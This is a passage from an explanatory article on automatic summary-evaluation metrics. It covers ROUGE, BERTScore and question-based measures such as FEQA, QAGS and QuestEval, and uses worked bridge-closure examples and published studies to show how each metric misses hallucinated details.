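Swapping the roles has no effect on ROUGE-1, which ignores word order. It affects ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, as in Lin's example of the gunman, but most of the word order in the longer bridge sentence is unchanged, so the swapped version still gets 0.79 on ROUGE-L, more than three times Candidate A's score.

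### Comparing with the source instead

A summary should be faithful to its source, so the obvious remedy is to count matches with the source. Word precision against the source is the share of the candidate's words that occur there. Candidate B and the true reference both score 13/14, because "after" is the only word in either that the source lacks. B's "March" counts as a match because the word occurs in the source. Candidate A scores 4/14, since only "on", "Mill", "Road" and "June" are in the source.

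If Candidate B had said "October" instead, its score would fall to 12/14. Word precision can therefore penalize a detail that is not in the source, though only by one word. It does not penalize a false statement made entirely of the source's words, a common form of intrinsic hallucination.

Counting word pairs helps a little. The source contains "until June" but not "until March", so the reference scores 7/13 and its false copy, Candidate B, scores 6/13. But Candidate B still ranks far above Candidate A, a faithful paraphrase that scores only 1/13.

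### The London mayor

False summaries from real systems can also score well. Maynez and colleagues give the ROUGE scores of five machine-written summaries of the BBC article about Zac Goldsmith:

| What the summary states | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zac Goldsmith will contest the election (accurate) | 66.7 | 40.0 | 51.9 |
| Zac Goldsmith, a "former London mayoral candidate", will stand | 50.0 | 26.7 | 37.5 |
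| "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" has been elected mayor | 45.7 | 6.1 | 28.6 |
| "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin" wants to be Labour's candidate | 42.4 | 25.8 | 36.4 |
| "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" is the chosen candidate | 35.3 | 12.5 | 23.5 |

The accurate summary scores highest on all three measures, so choosing by ROUGE would have given the right one here. But the others still score high for what they contain. The third summary gets the man's first name, his party and the result wrong, yet it scores 45.7 on ROUGE-1, above the 38.4 that the best of the five summarizers averaged over the 500 articles in the study.

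The Nigel Goldsmith summary gets a low ROUGE-2 score of 6.1, as it should. But the "Zac Goldwin" summary, which invents a politician and puts him in the wrong party's contest, scores 25.8, while the best system averaged 17.0. Anyone who saw only these numbers would take it for an above-average summary.

Maynez and colleagues concluded that ROUGE indicates how informative a summary is but is not enough to judge its overall quality. They also found that ROUGE tracked faithfulness less closely than entailment models did.

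### One reference for many good summaries

Two people can write good summaries of the same article and share few words. *References Matter* (2025) measured this on three collections with several human summaries for each document. Human summaries averaged only about 25 to 29 on ROUGE-L when scored against other people's summaries of the same document. In SummEval, one of the collections, the ROUGE-1 scores of different people's summaries of the same article typically ranged over about 35 points, while those of machine-written summaries ranged over fewer than 20.

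The choice of reference can therefore determine which summarizer scores highest. The same study repeatedly ranked 20 summarizers on SummEval, each time drawing one human reference at random for each article. The average Kendall's tau between pairs of ROUGE-1 rankings was only 0.51, and some pairs were unrelated or even slightly reversed. ROUGE needed five to ten references to be as stable as BERTScore was with one.

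Most datasets have only one reference per article, and it may not be a good one. For SummEval's articles, *References Matter* scored the original CNN/DailyMail references against ten summaries written by crowd workers. On measures that count n-grams, these references scored lower than the output of nearly every summarizer, including systems from 2017.

Adding references doesn't remove the bias against paraphrase. With the four bridge references from the previous section, and Lin's rule of keeping the highest score, ROUGE-1 for Candidate A rises from 0.21 to 0.36. Candidate C rises from 0.20 to 0.53, because two of the new references also use the words "cost", "£4" and "million". Candidate B stays at 0.93. C now gets fair credit for a fact that two writers thought worth including, but it also scores well above A, which covers much more.

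### Settings and software

The name "ROUGE" alone does not identify a single score, because the user chooses the type of match and whether to report recall, precision or F1. Before matching, the program can also stem words (reducing "closed" and "closes" to "close"), remove stopwords, or cut the summary to a fixed length.

In the bridge example, removing common words (stopwords) such as "the", "will", "until" and "being" raises Candidate A's ROUGE-1 score from 0.21 to 0.35 and lowers Candidate C's from 0.20 to 0. In Lin's tests on the 2001 summaries of several articles, removing stopwords raised the correlation between ROUGE-1 and human coverage scores from 0.53 to 0.87.

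Hong, Conroy and colleagues (2014), in *A Repository of State of the Art and Competitive Baseline Summaries*, found three published ROUGE-1 recall scores for the same system, CLASSY 04, on the same DUC 2004 task: 39.1, 38.3 and 30.8. Such differences arise partly because researchers truncate summaries differently. The official limit was 665 bytes, but some researchers cut summaries to 100 words, and a longer summary generally has higher recall. When Hong and colleagues scored twelve systems with identical settings, the best and worst were only 4.5 points apart, so someone comparing scores from different papers could mistake a change of settings for a better summarizer.

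Graham tested all 192 combinations of settings in the standard ROUGE program, again on DUC 2004. The system-level correlations between these variants and the combined human score ranged from 0.29 to 0.79. The lowest came from an unusual choice, the median ROUGE-4 score with stopwords removed, but even without those the range starts at 0.41. BLEU, a metric designed for translation, did as well as the best ROUGE variant, with a correlation of 0.80.

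Graham then rescored Hong and colleagues' systems with the version of ROUGE that had agreed best with human judgments. The fourth-place system moved to first, and the second-place system dropped to seventh. Some of the systems that changed places had been nearly tied, since the original top six were within 0.6 points of each other.

Researchers don't agree on which version of ROUGE to use. *Query-Focused Extractive Summarization for Sentiment Explanation* (2025) lists earlier papers that recommend ROUGE-2 recall, ROUGE-2 precision, and ROUGE-3 or ROUGE-4. It uses ROUGE-SU4 because its scores varied most between experiments, on the theory that more variation means more sensitivity to quality. That is a weak reason, since differences in length or vocabulary can also make scores vary.

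Errors in ROUGE software can make published scores wrong. In *Rogue Scores*, Grusky (2023) reviewed more than two thousand publications that used ROUGE. Most omitted settings needed to reproduce their scores, and many used defective reimplementations of the original program. Authors rarely name the software they used, so readers usually can't tell which scores are affected.

### Why people still use it

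ROUGE is quick, takes almost no compute and is easy to adapt to other languages. It also gives the same result every time if the program, settings and references stay the same. This makes it useful for checking whether a change to a summarizer has had a large effect on coverage.

ROUGE can distinguish between summarizers that differ widely in quality, but it is less useful for comparing good ones. In Graham's rescoring, each of the seven more advanced systems scored significantly higher than each of the five simple ones. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in ROUGE-2 among their top six systems, even though the summaries had few sentences in common.

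Reiter (2022), in *why is rouge so popular*, knew of no solid evidence that ROUGE scores predict how useful a summary is in the real world.

By 2010, researchers expected every summarization paper to report ROUGE, according to *NLG Evaluation* (2026), a history of methods for evaluating computer-generated text. ROUGE is still common. *References Matter* found it in 79% of the summarization papers from three major conferences in 2023 and 2024, and BERTScore in 44%.

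Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analyzed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025 and found that ROUGE and BERTScore still dominate the automatic evaluation of summaries. LLM judges (language models prompted to rate a text) appeared in 46% of all the 2025 papers, but researchers have mostly added newer measures alongside the old ones. In a sample of 50 papers checked by hand, researchers stated which quality ROUGE was supposed to measure in only 11% of their mentions of it. Yang and colleagues recommend ROUGE as a baseline for coverage but advise against using it to support claims about factual consistency.

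*STRUCTSURVEY* (2026) makes such a claim about a system that writes surveys of research papers. The system's ROUGE-1 recall was 0.448, up from 0.419 for an earlier system, while precision was about the same. The paper takes the steady precision as a sign that the longer surveys contain no extraneous material. But precision only measures the share of a summary's words that match the reference, and Candidate B's is 0.93. The gains in F1 also tended to be larger where the new system wrote more, with a correlation of 0.67 for ROUGE-1 and 0.39 for ROUGE-2.

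Several researchers have tried to fix ROUGE's problem with paraphrase by loosening what counts as a match. *Neural Text Summarization* (Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues, 2019) describes one version that accepts synonyms from a dictionary and another that gives partial credit to words with similar meanings. None of these versions was widely adopted. They could raise Candidate A's score by matching "shut" with "close" and "spotted" with "found", but they would not lower Candidate B's, because 13 of its 14 words already match exactly.

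## What does BERTScore add to word matching, and what does it still miss?

BERTScore also compares a candidate with a reference word by word, but two words can match without being identical. In *BERTScore*, Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) give the example of the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", because it counts only identical words and the first candidate shares "people like" with the reference. BERTScore can match "consumers" with "people" and "imported" with "foreign".

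### Words as vectors

A language model represents each word as a vector, or list of numbers, called an embedding. Early embeddings gave a word the same vector wherever it appeared. BERT, the 2018 language model that BERTScore is named after, produces contextual embeddings, which depend on the surrounding text. For example, "close" has one vector in "close the bridge" and another in "close to the bridge".

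BERT's developers trained it to predict missing words in a large amount of text. Words that fit the same gaps, such as "found" and "spotted" in "Engineers ___ cracks", tend to get similar vectors.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

We get u · v by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. |u| and |v| are the lengths of the vectors. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Vectors that point the same way have a similarity of 1, vectors at right angles have 0, and opposite vectors have −1.

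### Computing the score

BERTScore splits both texts into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a contextual embedding for each. It then compares every candidate token with every reference token:

- **Recall:** for each reference token, take its highest similarity to any candidate token, then average over the reference.
- **Precision:** for each candidate token, take its highest similarity to any reference token, then average over the candidate.
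- **F1:** combine precision and recall with the usual formula.

BERTScore matches each token to the most similar token in the other text, even if that token already has a match. Zhang and colleagues call this greedy matching. MoverScore, a similar measure from the same year, finds the best overall matching between the two texts. When Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches with the same embeddings, neither was consistently better. If there are several references, BERTScore keeps the highest score.

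The user can choose the language model. The default for English in Hugging Face's version is RoBERTa-large, a larger model based on BERT. The embeddings come from the 17th of its 24 layers. Scores computed from that layer agreed best with human ratings on the translations that Zhang and colleagues used for tuning.

An optional step gives rare words more weight. The weight of a token is its inverse document frequency (idf):

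idf = −log(share of the references in the test set that contain the token)

A word that appears in nearly every reference, such as "the", then has almost no weight. Zhang and colleagues found that this weighting helped with image captions but made little consistent difference for translations.

A further option rescales the scores, which otherwise fall within a narrow range. With RoBERTa-large they are often between 0.85 and 0.95, according to *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines*, a note by three of the measure's creators. They pair up sentences at random, take the average score of these unrelated pairs as a baseline b, and compute:

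rescaled score = (score − b) / (1 − b)

After rescaling, unrelated sentences score about 0, and the average score on one set of German-to-English translations drops from 0.93 to 0.58. Rescaling doesn't change the ranking of the candidates, but rescaled scores aren't comparable with raw ones.

The creators' software, *bert-score 0.3.13*, prints a code with each result that records the model, layer, weighting and version. If authors report this code, readers can avoid much of the confusion that surrounds ROUGE settings. Other implementations have different defaults. For example, *Source code for modern_bert_score.bert_score* uses a newer model, ModernBERT, and its scores are not comparable with those from RoBERTa-large.

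### An example with assumed similarities

This example uses assumed similarities to keep the arithmetic simple. Identical words have a similarity of 1.0. Words with related meanings have 0.9, and so do "June" and "March". All other pairs have 0.7. In reality, changing one word slightly alters the embeddings of the words around it, so even identical words rarely have a similarity of exactly 1.

Thirteen of Candidate B's 14 words match the bridge reference at 1.0, and "March" matches "June" at 0.9, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 13.9/14 = 0.993.

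Candidate A ("Experts spotted damage, so a crossing on Mill Road is being shut till June") shares three words with the reference. Six others match words with related meanings at 0.9, such as "crossing" for "bridge" and "till" for "until". The remaining five match at 0.7. Its score is (3 + 5.4 + 3.5) / 14 = 0.85.

Candidate C ("The work will cost £4 million") has a precision of (2 + 4 × 0.7) / 6 = 0.80. For recall, both occurrences of "the" in the reference can match the single "the" in C, which gives (3 + 11 × 0.7) / 14 = 0.76. Its F1 is 0.78.

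ROUGE-1 gave A and C nearly the same score, at 0.21 and 0.20. BERTScore puts A clearly ahead, as a measure of coverage should. But B, with its false date, still scores highest. A would overtake B only if the 11 words in A that differ from the reference had an average similarity above 0.99. Weighting rare words more heavily would not help much, because B would still score 0.95 even if the month carried half the total weight in each sentence.

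### Translations, captions and word order

Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on the output of 351 translation systems and 12 image captioning systems. The largest improvement was in judging single sentences. For translations into English from seven languages in a 2018 competition, BERTScore's correlation with human ratings (Kendall's tau) ranged from 0.26 to 0.55, compared with 0.15 to 0.42 for BLEU.

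BLEU was already good at ranking whole translation systems, so BERTScore had less to add there. For German to English, the system-level Pearson correlation rose from 0.971 with BLEU to 0.999 with BERTScore. For Turkish to English, it fell from 0.66 to 0.50, but that comparison included only five systems.

The table compares BLEU with the three versions of BERTScore, without idf weighting, on three tasks. In the last task, which comes from an appendix and is the closest to summarization, people rated how well a shortened sentence or paragraph preserved the meaning of the original.

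| Task and type of correlation | BLEU | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences, German to English (Kendall) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Captioning systems (Pearson) | −0.02 | −0.11 | 0.89 | 0.32 |
| Shortened texts, meaning (Pearson) | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

Precision and recall work about equally well for translations, where the candidate should contain the same information as the reference. Recall works much better for captions and shortened texts, probably because the judges mainly cared about whether the important content was included. Zhang and colleagues recommend F1 in general, but for captions it was far worse than recall alone. None of these tests measured whether a summary was faithful to its source.

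Contextual embeddings also make BERTScore more sensitive to word order. ROUGE-1 gives a perfect score to the bridge sentence with the council and the engineers swapped. Zhang and colleagues tested sentence pairs with similar swaps, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York", mixed with pairs that really were paraphrases. ROUGE-L scored a true paraphrase above a false one 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. BERTScore did so 69% of the time, which still leaves about three in ten comparisons wrong.

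### Months, names, numbers and opposites

Words with different meanings can also fit the same gaps. Both "June" and "March" fit "The bridge will close until ___", and both "succeeded" and "failed" fit "The talks have ___". Training a model to predict missing words therefore gives many contrasting words similar embeddings. BERTScore relies on embedding similarity to match "found" with "spotted", and it has no separate way to distinguish such synonyms from contrasting words like "June" and "March".

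Zhang and colleagues reported this weakness themselves. They ranked 560 translated sentences by their similarity to the reference, once using human ratings and once using BERTScore. One translation said that a lack of "knowledge of English" was an obstacle to finding work, but the reference said German. People ranked it 558th, while BERTScore ranked it 131st. Another said Hungary closed its border on Tuesday night instead of Monday night. People ranked it 413th, and BERTScore ranked it 135th. BERTScore also ranked one translation much lower than people did. It gave a man's height as 1.80 meters instead of 5 ft 11 in, and ranked 124th with people but 551st with BERTScore.

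Hanna and Bojar (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*, measured how much similar wording can hide an error. They used German sentences with three English versions: a machine translation containing errors, the same translation after a person had corrected it, and an independent human translation. They then ran two tests:

- With the independent translation as the reference, the corrected version should score higher than the faulty one. It did in at least 97% of cases, whatever the type of error.
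- With the corrected version as the reference, the independent translation should score higher than the faulty one. For most types of error it did in only 44% to 50% of cases.

Correcting a translation almost always raised its BERTScore, so the metric is sensitive to errors. But a harmless change of wording affects the score about as much, so a faulty text that resembles the reference can score higher than a correct one that doesn't, as with candidates A and B. BLEU did much worse than BERTScore, getting less than 13% correct in the harder test.

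BERTScore is particularly poor at distinguishing numbers. Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FinNuE*, found that two sentences identical except for "a 2% revenue increase" and "a 20% revenue increase" scored 0.97. "Revenue increased by 4%" scored higher against the same sentence with 40% (0.976) than with 3.56% (0.964). They attribute this to how the software splits numbers into tokens. "3.56" becomes three tokens, "3", "." and "56", while "4" and "40" are one token each and match well.

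They then made thousands of copies of sentences from financial texts, changing the numbers. When they compared altered copies of the same sentence, BERTScore ranked the copy with the nearest number above the one with the farthest in 92% of cases for random changes and 83% for changes such as an extra digit or a different date. When they compared changes across different sentences, accuracy fell to 67% and 48%. The second test is harsh because it measures the absolute size of a change, so a slight change to a large sum can count as bigger than a tenfold error in a small one. A model trained further on financial documents did no better.

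Other studies found that BERTScore has similar weaknesses when scoring translations. *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021) concluded that it does not adequately penalize replacing a word with its opposite. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) searched for damaging edits that BERTScore would miss, and found that changing "seven" coworkers to "eight" raised the score by 0.28%.

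Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, altered the references instead of the candidates. They scored machine translations from English into German, Chinese and Korean against clean and altered references, and measured how far the score fell:

| Change to the reference | Average drop in BERTScore |
|---|---|
| Typing errors, which leave the meaning intact | 0.094 |
| Replacement by a translation into a third language | 0.060 |
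| A neighboring passage from the same document added | 0.023 |
| A negation added or removed | 0.011 |

Reversing the meaning of the reference changed the score about an eighth as much as adding typing errors throughout it. One reason is that the typing errors changed many words, while a negation usually changes one or two.

When Kim and colleagues replaced the names in the reference with other names, BERTScore went up in 95% of cases. This is hard to interpret because the same replacements raised chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters, by 43 points out of 100, more than different names alone could. The rest of the wording in the altered references must also have been closer to the machine translations. The result is still consistent with Hanna and Bojar's finding that similar wording outweighs errors, but it doesn't show how much a wrong name lowers BERTScore.

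There is less evidence of this kind on summaries. *A Comparative Study of Evaluation Metrics for Long-Document Financial Narrative Summarization* (2026) tested BERTScore on machine-written summaries corrupted by dropping, shuffling or replacing words. BERTScore distinguished the corrupted summaries from the originals with 60% accuracy.

### Shared topics and shared facts

Two summaries can use similar words because they state the same facts or only because they are about the same subject. Deutsch and Roth (2021), in *Understanding the Extent to which Content Quality Metrics Measure the Information Quality*, tried to find out which kind of similarity ROUGE and BERTScore measure.

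ROUGE-1 and BERTScore recall can both be treated as sums of weighted links between words. ROUGE-1 links identical words and gives each link a weight of 1. BERTScore recall links each reference word to the most similar word in the candidate and uses their similarity as the weight. We can then calculate what share of the total weight comes from words that express the same fact.

Deutsch and Roth analyzed summaries by 58 systems from the TAC 2008 evaluation, which had 48 sets of news articles with four reference summaries each. Annotators had already marked the SCUs in every summary for the Pyramid method. Deutsch and Roth counted a link between two words as shared information if both words belonged to the same SCU. On average, only 25% of the ROUGE-1 score and 15% of BERTScore came from such links. The 25% is an upper limit, because they chose the most favorable pairing when a word occurred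 more than once. Every summary got less than half of its BERTScore from shared SCUs.

For example, Candidate C has no facts in common with the bridge reference but still scores 0.78 with the assumed similarities, all of it from words in different SCUs. BERTScore links every word to a word in the other text, and even unrelated words have fairly high similarities. This probably accounts for part of the difference between 15% and 25%. Subtracting a baseline from each link would raise BERTScore's share without improving how it ranks summaries.

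Their second analysis used grammar to sort the links in the TAC summaries and in a set of abstractive summaries from CNN/DailyMail. Links between nouns, verbs, names and other keywords counted as shared topics. Links counted as shared information only when a verb matched along with its subject, object or both, as in "engineers found". The table gives each category's share of the score.

| Type of link | ROUGE-1, TAC | BERTScore, TAC | ROUGE-1, CNN/DailyMail | BERTScore, CNN/DailyMail |
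|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 70.6% | 57.9% | 75.0% | 59.2% |
| Stopwords | 54.6% | 32.4% | 48.4% | 28.7% |
| Verb with subject or object | 2.2% | 0.9% | 6.7% | 3.2% |

The columns do not add up to 100% because a link can belong to more than one category. For example, "the" in "the bridge" is both a stopword and part of a noun phrase. Complete matches of subject, verb and object made up only 0.3% of ROUGE-1 and 0.1% of BERTScore on the TAC summaries.

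ROUGE's share drops from 25% to 2.2% because grammar is a much stricter test of shared information than SCUs are. Deutsch and Roth acknowledge that a phrase such as "the Turkish journalist" gives someone's nationality without a verb. The exact percentages therefore depend heavily on how information is defined, but topic matches far outweigh information matches on both datasets.

Deutsch and Roth could not break down every measure's score in this way, so they calculated how ten others correlated with ROUGE-1 and the Pyramid score. On individual summaries, all ten correlated more strongly with ROUGE-1, mostly by about 0.2. BERTScore's correlations were 0.74 with ROUGE-1 and 0.59 with the Pyramid score. They infer that most of these measures capture shared information no better than ROUGE does.

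QAEval, which Deutsch and Roth helped design, came closest to being an exception. It generates questions from the reference and looks for the answers in the candidate. It correlated at 0.59 with ROUGE-1 and 0.57 with the Pyramid score, and 42% of its score came from shared summary content units (SCUs).

A measure can reflect information that it does not count directly. For example, a summary that mentions the Mill Road bridge, engineers and cracks will usually state the right facts about them. When Deutsch and Roth restricted ROUGE to noun phrases, its system-level correlation with human ratings of the TAC summaries barely fell, from 0.80 to 0.79, and its summary-level correlation fell from 0.49 to 0.45. Conversely, PyrEval automates the Pyramid method and looks for content units directly, but its correlation with human Pyramid scores was the lowest of all the measures, at 0.35.

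ROUGE and BERTScore can still be useful for comparing coverage, but these results undermine the idea that a high score confirms that the facts match. Shared topics are a good sign of shared facts only if summarizers that choose the right topics also get the details right. Candidate B covers the right topics but gets a detail wrong, and a measure of faithfulness has to detect that kind of error.

### Reference or source, precision or recall

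BERTScore can also compare a candidate with its source. With precision and recall, this makes four possible scores:

| | Against the reference | Against the source |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How much of the candidate resembles something in the reference | How much of the candidate resembles something in the source |
| Recall | How much of the reference the candidate covers | How much of the source the candidate covers |

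Only precision against the source corresponds to the definition of faithfulness, which requires the source to support everything in the candidate. Precision against the reference penalizes true details that the reference leaves out. Recall against the source is low for any short summary, since it must omit most of the source. Recall of either kind does little to penalize false additions. If Candidate A also said "The mayor has resigned", each reference word could still match the same candidate word as before. F1 combines precision with recall, so F1 against the source also penalizes a summary for being short.

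In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), higher BERTScore precision went with less hallucinated content, as labeled by human annotators. The correlation was −0.58, compared with −0.24 for recall. But precision had almost no correlation with the annotators' "incorrect" label (−0.02).

The bridge candidates show why precision against the source can still miss errors. With the same assumed similarities, Candidate C, a faithful summary, rightly scores 1.00 because the source contains all its words, but Candidate A, which is equally faithful, scores only 0.87. Candidate B scores 0.98, the same as the true reference, because the source contains the word "March". In practice, the contextual embeddings of "until March" and "in March" would differ a little, but B's "March" can match either "March" or "June" in the source, whichever is closer. Changing the month to October, which the source never mentions,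 would lower the score only to 0.97.

Long sources are also a problem for BERTScore. The TorchMetrics implementation has a default maximum length of 512 tokens, which many news articles exceed. If the software cuts off the rest, a true summary statement drawn from the end of the article loses its best match. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) avoids this limit by comparing each summary sentence with one source sentence at a time and keeping the highest score, but this penalizes a summary sentence that, like the bridge reference, combines facts from several places.

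Durmus and colleagues give an example of an unfaithful sentence that BERTScore missed. The source sentence is about the black poplar, one of Britain's rarest native trees, of which about 2,500 remain. The summary sentence is about "Northern Ireland's first trees" being on the Welsh Architecture Trust's list of the year's best trees. The two sentences have little in common besides trees, but their BERTScore is 83.06%. They conclude that BERTScore tends to give higher scores to sentences with overlapping concepts, even when their content differs.

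That score of 83.06% may be much less impressive than it looks. The example output in *bert-score 0.3.13* gives a raw F1 of 0.959 and a rescaled value of 0.759, which implies a baseline of about 0.831 for RoBERTa-large. If Durmus and colleagues used that model without rescaling, 83.06% is what two random sentences would score. The rescaled value would be about 0, so BERTScore would have rated the sentence about trees as low as it rates almost anything. Candidate B is a more serious failure, because its score would stay close to 1 after rescaling.

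## How does FEQA use questions to check a summary against its source?

In one summary that Durmus and colleagues studied, the world's oldest person "has died on March 5, 1898". According to the article, she was born on that date and died a few weeks after turning 117. Every word of the summary is in the article, so counting shared words can't expose the mistake, but asking when she died can. FEQA (Faithfulness Evaluation with Question Answering) automates this kind of check.

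### From sentence to score

FEQA scores one summary sentence at a time:

1. A parser and a name-recognition program pick out the noun phrases and named entities in the sentence. Each one becomes an expected answer.
2. For each expected answer, the language model BART rewrites the sentence as a question. Durmus and colleagues trained it on QA2D, a dataset that pairs statements with questions. Given "Sally was born in 1958" with the year marked, it should produce "When was Sally born?"
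3. A second model, the reader, searches the source for the answer. This is a version of BERT trained on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages.
4. The program compares the reader's answer with the expected one, using F1 over the words they share.
5. The sentence's score is the average F1 over all its questions.

The choice of question-answering model affects how FEQA handles invented details. SQuAD 2.0 includes questions that the passage can't answer, so a model trained on it can output "no answer", which FEQA counts as a mismatch. The code that Durmus and colleagues released includes a model trained on the first version of SQuAD, which has no such questions. That model always returns a phrase from the source, even if the phrase doesn't answer the question.

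In one published example, a football report named Ross Wallace and Steven Reid as players who could return from injury, but the summary named Dean Marney and Steven Reid. FEQA masked "Dean Marney" in the summary and produced the clumsy question "Who and Steven Reid could return for the premier league match?" Using the report, the question-answering model answered "Ross Wallace", which shares no words with "Dean Marney", so the F1 score was 0.

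### Scoring the bridge summaries

The table shows FEQA applied by hand to the three bridge candidates, assuming that the questions are short and clear and that the reader always finds the right answer. F1 ignores "a" and "the".

| Candidate | Expected answer | Question | Answer in the source | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Experts | Who spotted damage? | Engineers | 0 |
| A | damage | What did experts spot? | cracks | 0 |
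| A | a crossing on Mill Road | What is being shut? | the Mill Road bridge | 0.57 |
| A | June | Until when? | June | 1 |
| B | The council | Who will close the bridge? | The city council | 0.67 |
| B | the Mill Road bridge | What will the council close? | the Mill Road bridge | 1 |
| B | March | Until when? | June | 0 |
| B | engineers | Who found cracks? | Engineers | 1 |
| B | cracks | What did engineers find? | cracks | 1 |
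| C | The work | What will cost £4 million? | The work | 1 |
| C | £4 million | How much will the work cost? | £4 million | 1 |

Candidate C averages 1.00, B averages 0.73 and A averages 0.39. FEQA rightly gives a perfect score to C, which ROUGE and BERTScore rank last because it omits the main news. FEQA also detects B's false date. But B scores higher than A, a faithful paraphrase, because the last step before averaging compares words, so "experts" scores 0 against "engineers", just as "March" does against "June".

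Averaging also dilutes the one error in B. With 20 expected answers instead of five, a single false date would lower an otherwise perfect score only to 0.95. Scoring a sentence by its worst answer would avoid this, but it would require a very reliable reader. If the reader handled each question correctly 78% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would get all five questions right for only 29% of sentences, so most faithful sentences would fail.

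### How often the steps go wrong

Durmus and colleagues checked 100 randomly chosen question-answer pairs by hand. About 94% of the questions were mostly grammatical and suited the masked phrase. For 78% of the pairs, the question-answering model worked as intended, answering correctly if the summary sentence was faithful and otherwise giving a different answer or none. Most of its mistakes (14% of pairs) were about whether the article contained an answer. It also made more mistakes on long articles.

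In 16% of cases, the reader was right but F1 lowered the score because the wording differed. The paper's example is "Donald Trump" against "the President of the United States Donald Trump", which has an F1 of 0.5. If these cases were all among the 78% that the reader handled correctly, only about 62 of the 100 pairs were scored correctly.

*Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) introduced QAGS, a similar measure that appeared in the same year as FEQA and had the same problems. QAGS answers each question twice, once from the source and once from the summary, and compares the answers. FEQA treats the masked phrase as the right answer to its question. QAGS tests this, and discards any question that its question-answering model can't answer from the summary. QAGS generates up to 100 questions for each summary and keeps the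 20 that the question generator rates most probable.

Wang and colleagues examined 400 of these questions and their answers on XSum:

| Problem | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The question was nonsense | 8.75% |
| The source could not answer the question, usually because the summary had invented something | 8.25% |
| The reader answered wrongly from the summary | 1.75% |
| The reader answered wrongly from the source | 32.5% |
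| Both answers were right, but F1 missed the match | 8% |

The question-answering model did much worse on the source, which is longer and words things differently than the summary. Using a stronger model did not help. Wang and colleagues tried three versions of BERT, and the scores from the one that did best on SQuAD correlated least with human judgments of CNN/DailyMail summaries (0.51, against 0.55 for the weakest version). This is odd if a third of the source answers are wrong, since a stronger model should get more of them right. Perhaps skill at answering SQuAD's questions about Wikipedia passages carries over poorly to machine-written questions about machine-generated summaries.

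Comparing answers by shared words can also be too lenient. In one QAGS example, the article named an attacker as Usman Khan and the summary called him Faisal Khan. The shared surname gives an F1 of 0.5, the same score as the correct answer about Donald Trump. In another example, the comparison was too strict. "Six separate catacombs" and "ancient Egypt" were both correct answers to where some birds were found, but scored 0 because they share no words.

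### Errors that a better reader would not fix

FEQA is good at detecting when a summary attaches a name to the wrong action. If the council and the engineers swapped roles in the bridge reference, FEQA would give a score of 0.6 because the answers to "Who will close the bridge?" and "Who found cracks?" would both be wrong.

Other errors are harder to detect because FEQA's expected answers are all names and noun phrases. Take three of the false sentences used earlier to illustrate types of error:

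- "The council voted to demolish the bridge." FEQA can ask who voted and what they voted to demolish, but never what they voted to do to the bridge. If the reader overlooks the wrong verb, both answers match.
- "Engineers found cracks because the council closed the bridge." The people and things are all correct, and no question asks about "because".
- "Engineers found cracks. They voted to close the bridge." FEQA takes the second sentence by itself. If it masks "They", the expected answer is a pronoun, which won't match the source even when it refers to the right people. If it doesn't, no question tests who "they" are.

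A question generated from a false sentence can also repeat the falsehood. "What did the council vote to demolish?" has no true answer, but a question-answering model that picks the best-fitting phrase in the source may return "the Mill Road bridge". The false sentence then gets a full score for that question.

Maynez and colleagues saw this happen when they tested their own question-based check on XSum. In one summary, Leeds United came from 2-0 down to beat Huddersfield Town in a cup match. Annotators found hallucinated content in it, but when asked which team Leeds had beaten, the question-answering model still answered "Huddersfield Town" from the article. In another summary, a coal mine had collapsed "as a result of the loss of a coal mine". The generated question was what type of mine had collapsed, and the answer from the article, "coal", matched the summary.

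Only 19% to 23% of the questions got the expected answer from the articles, and human-written summaries scored slightly lower than machine-written ones. The scores had almost no relation to the annotators' judgments of faithfulness. Maynez and colleagues suspected that errors built up from step to step, since their question generator had learned from human-written text but had to work from false machine-written sentences. They also doubted that matching answers are a good test of faithfulness for one-sentence summaries. FEQA uses different models, and its scores agreed somewhat with human labels on XSum, but it is open to the same lucky matches.

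### Asking questions about the source

FEQA and QAGS can't penalize Candidate C for leaving out the news, because all their questions come from the summary. *QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) added a second set of questions, generated from the source and answered from the summary. The questions from the summary measure precision, those from the source measure recall, and the final score is the F1 of the two.

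A summary does not need to answer every question about its source, so QuestEval weights the questions by importance. A model trained on existing summaries sets the weights by predicting which questions a human-written summary would answer.

For recall, QuestEval uses the question-answering model's confidence that the summary contains an answer at all, rather than comparing the answers. Scialom and colleagues chose this because comparing words would give "ACL" a score of 0 against "Association for Computational Linguistics". The drawback is that a wrong answer also gets credit. In their example, a guard slips at Buckingham Palace in the article, but the summary places the accident at St James's Palace. They mark the summary's answer as wrong, but their recall formula would give it credit, so only the precision half could catch the error.

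The table shows how well each half agrees with human ratings, as summary-level Pearson correlations.

| Questions from | Consistency, SummEval | Relevance, SummEval | Correctness, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The summary | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| The source | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

Adding questions from the source makes QuestEval a better measure of general quality but a worse measure of faithfulness, so the precision half alone is better for detecting hallucination.

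### Improving each step

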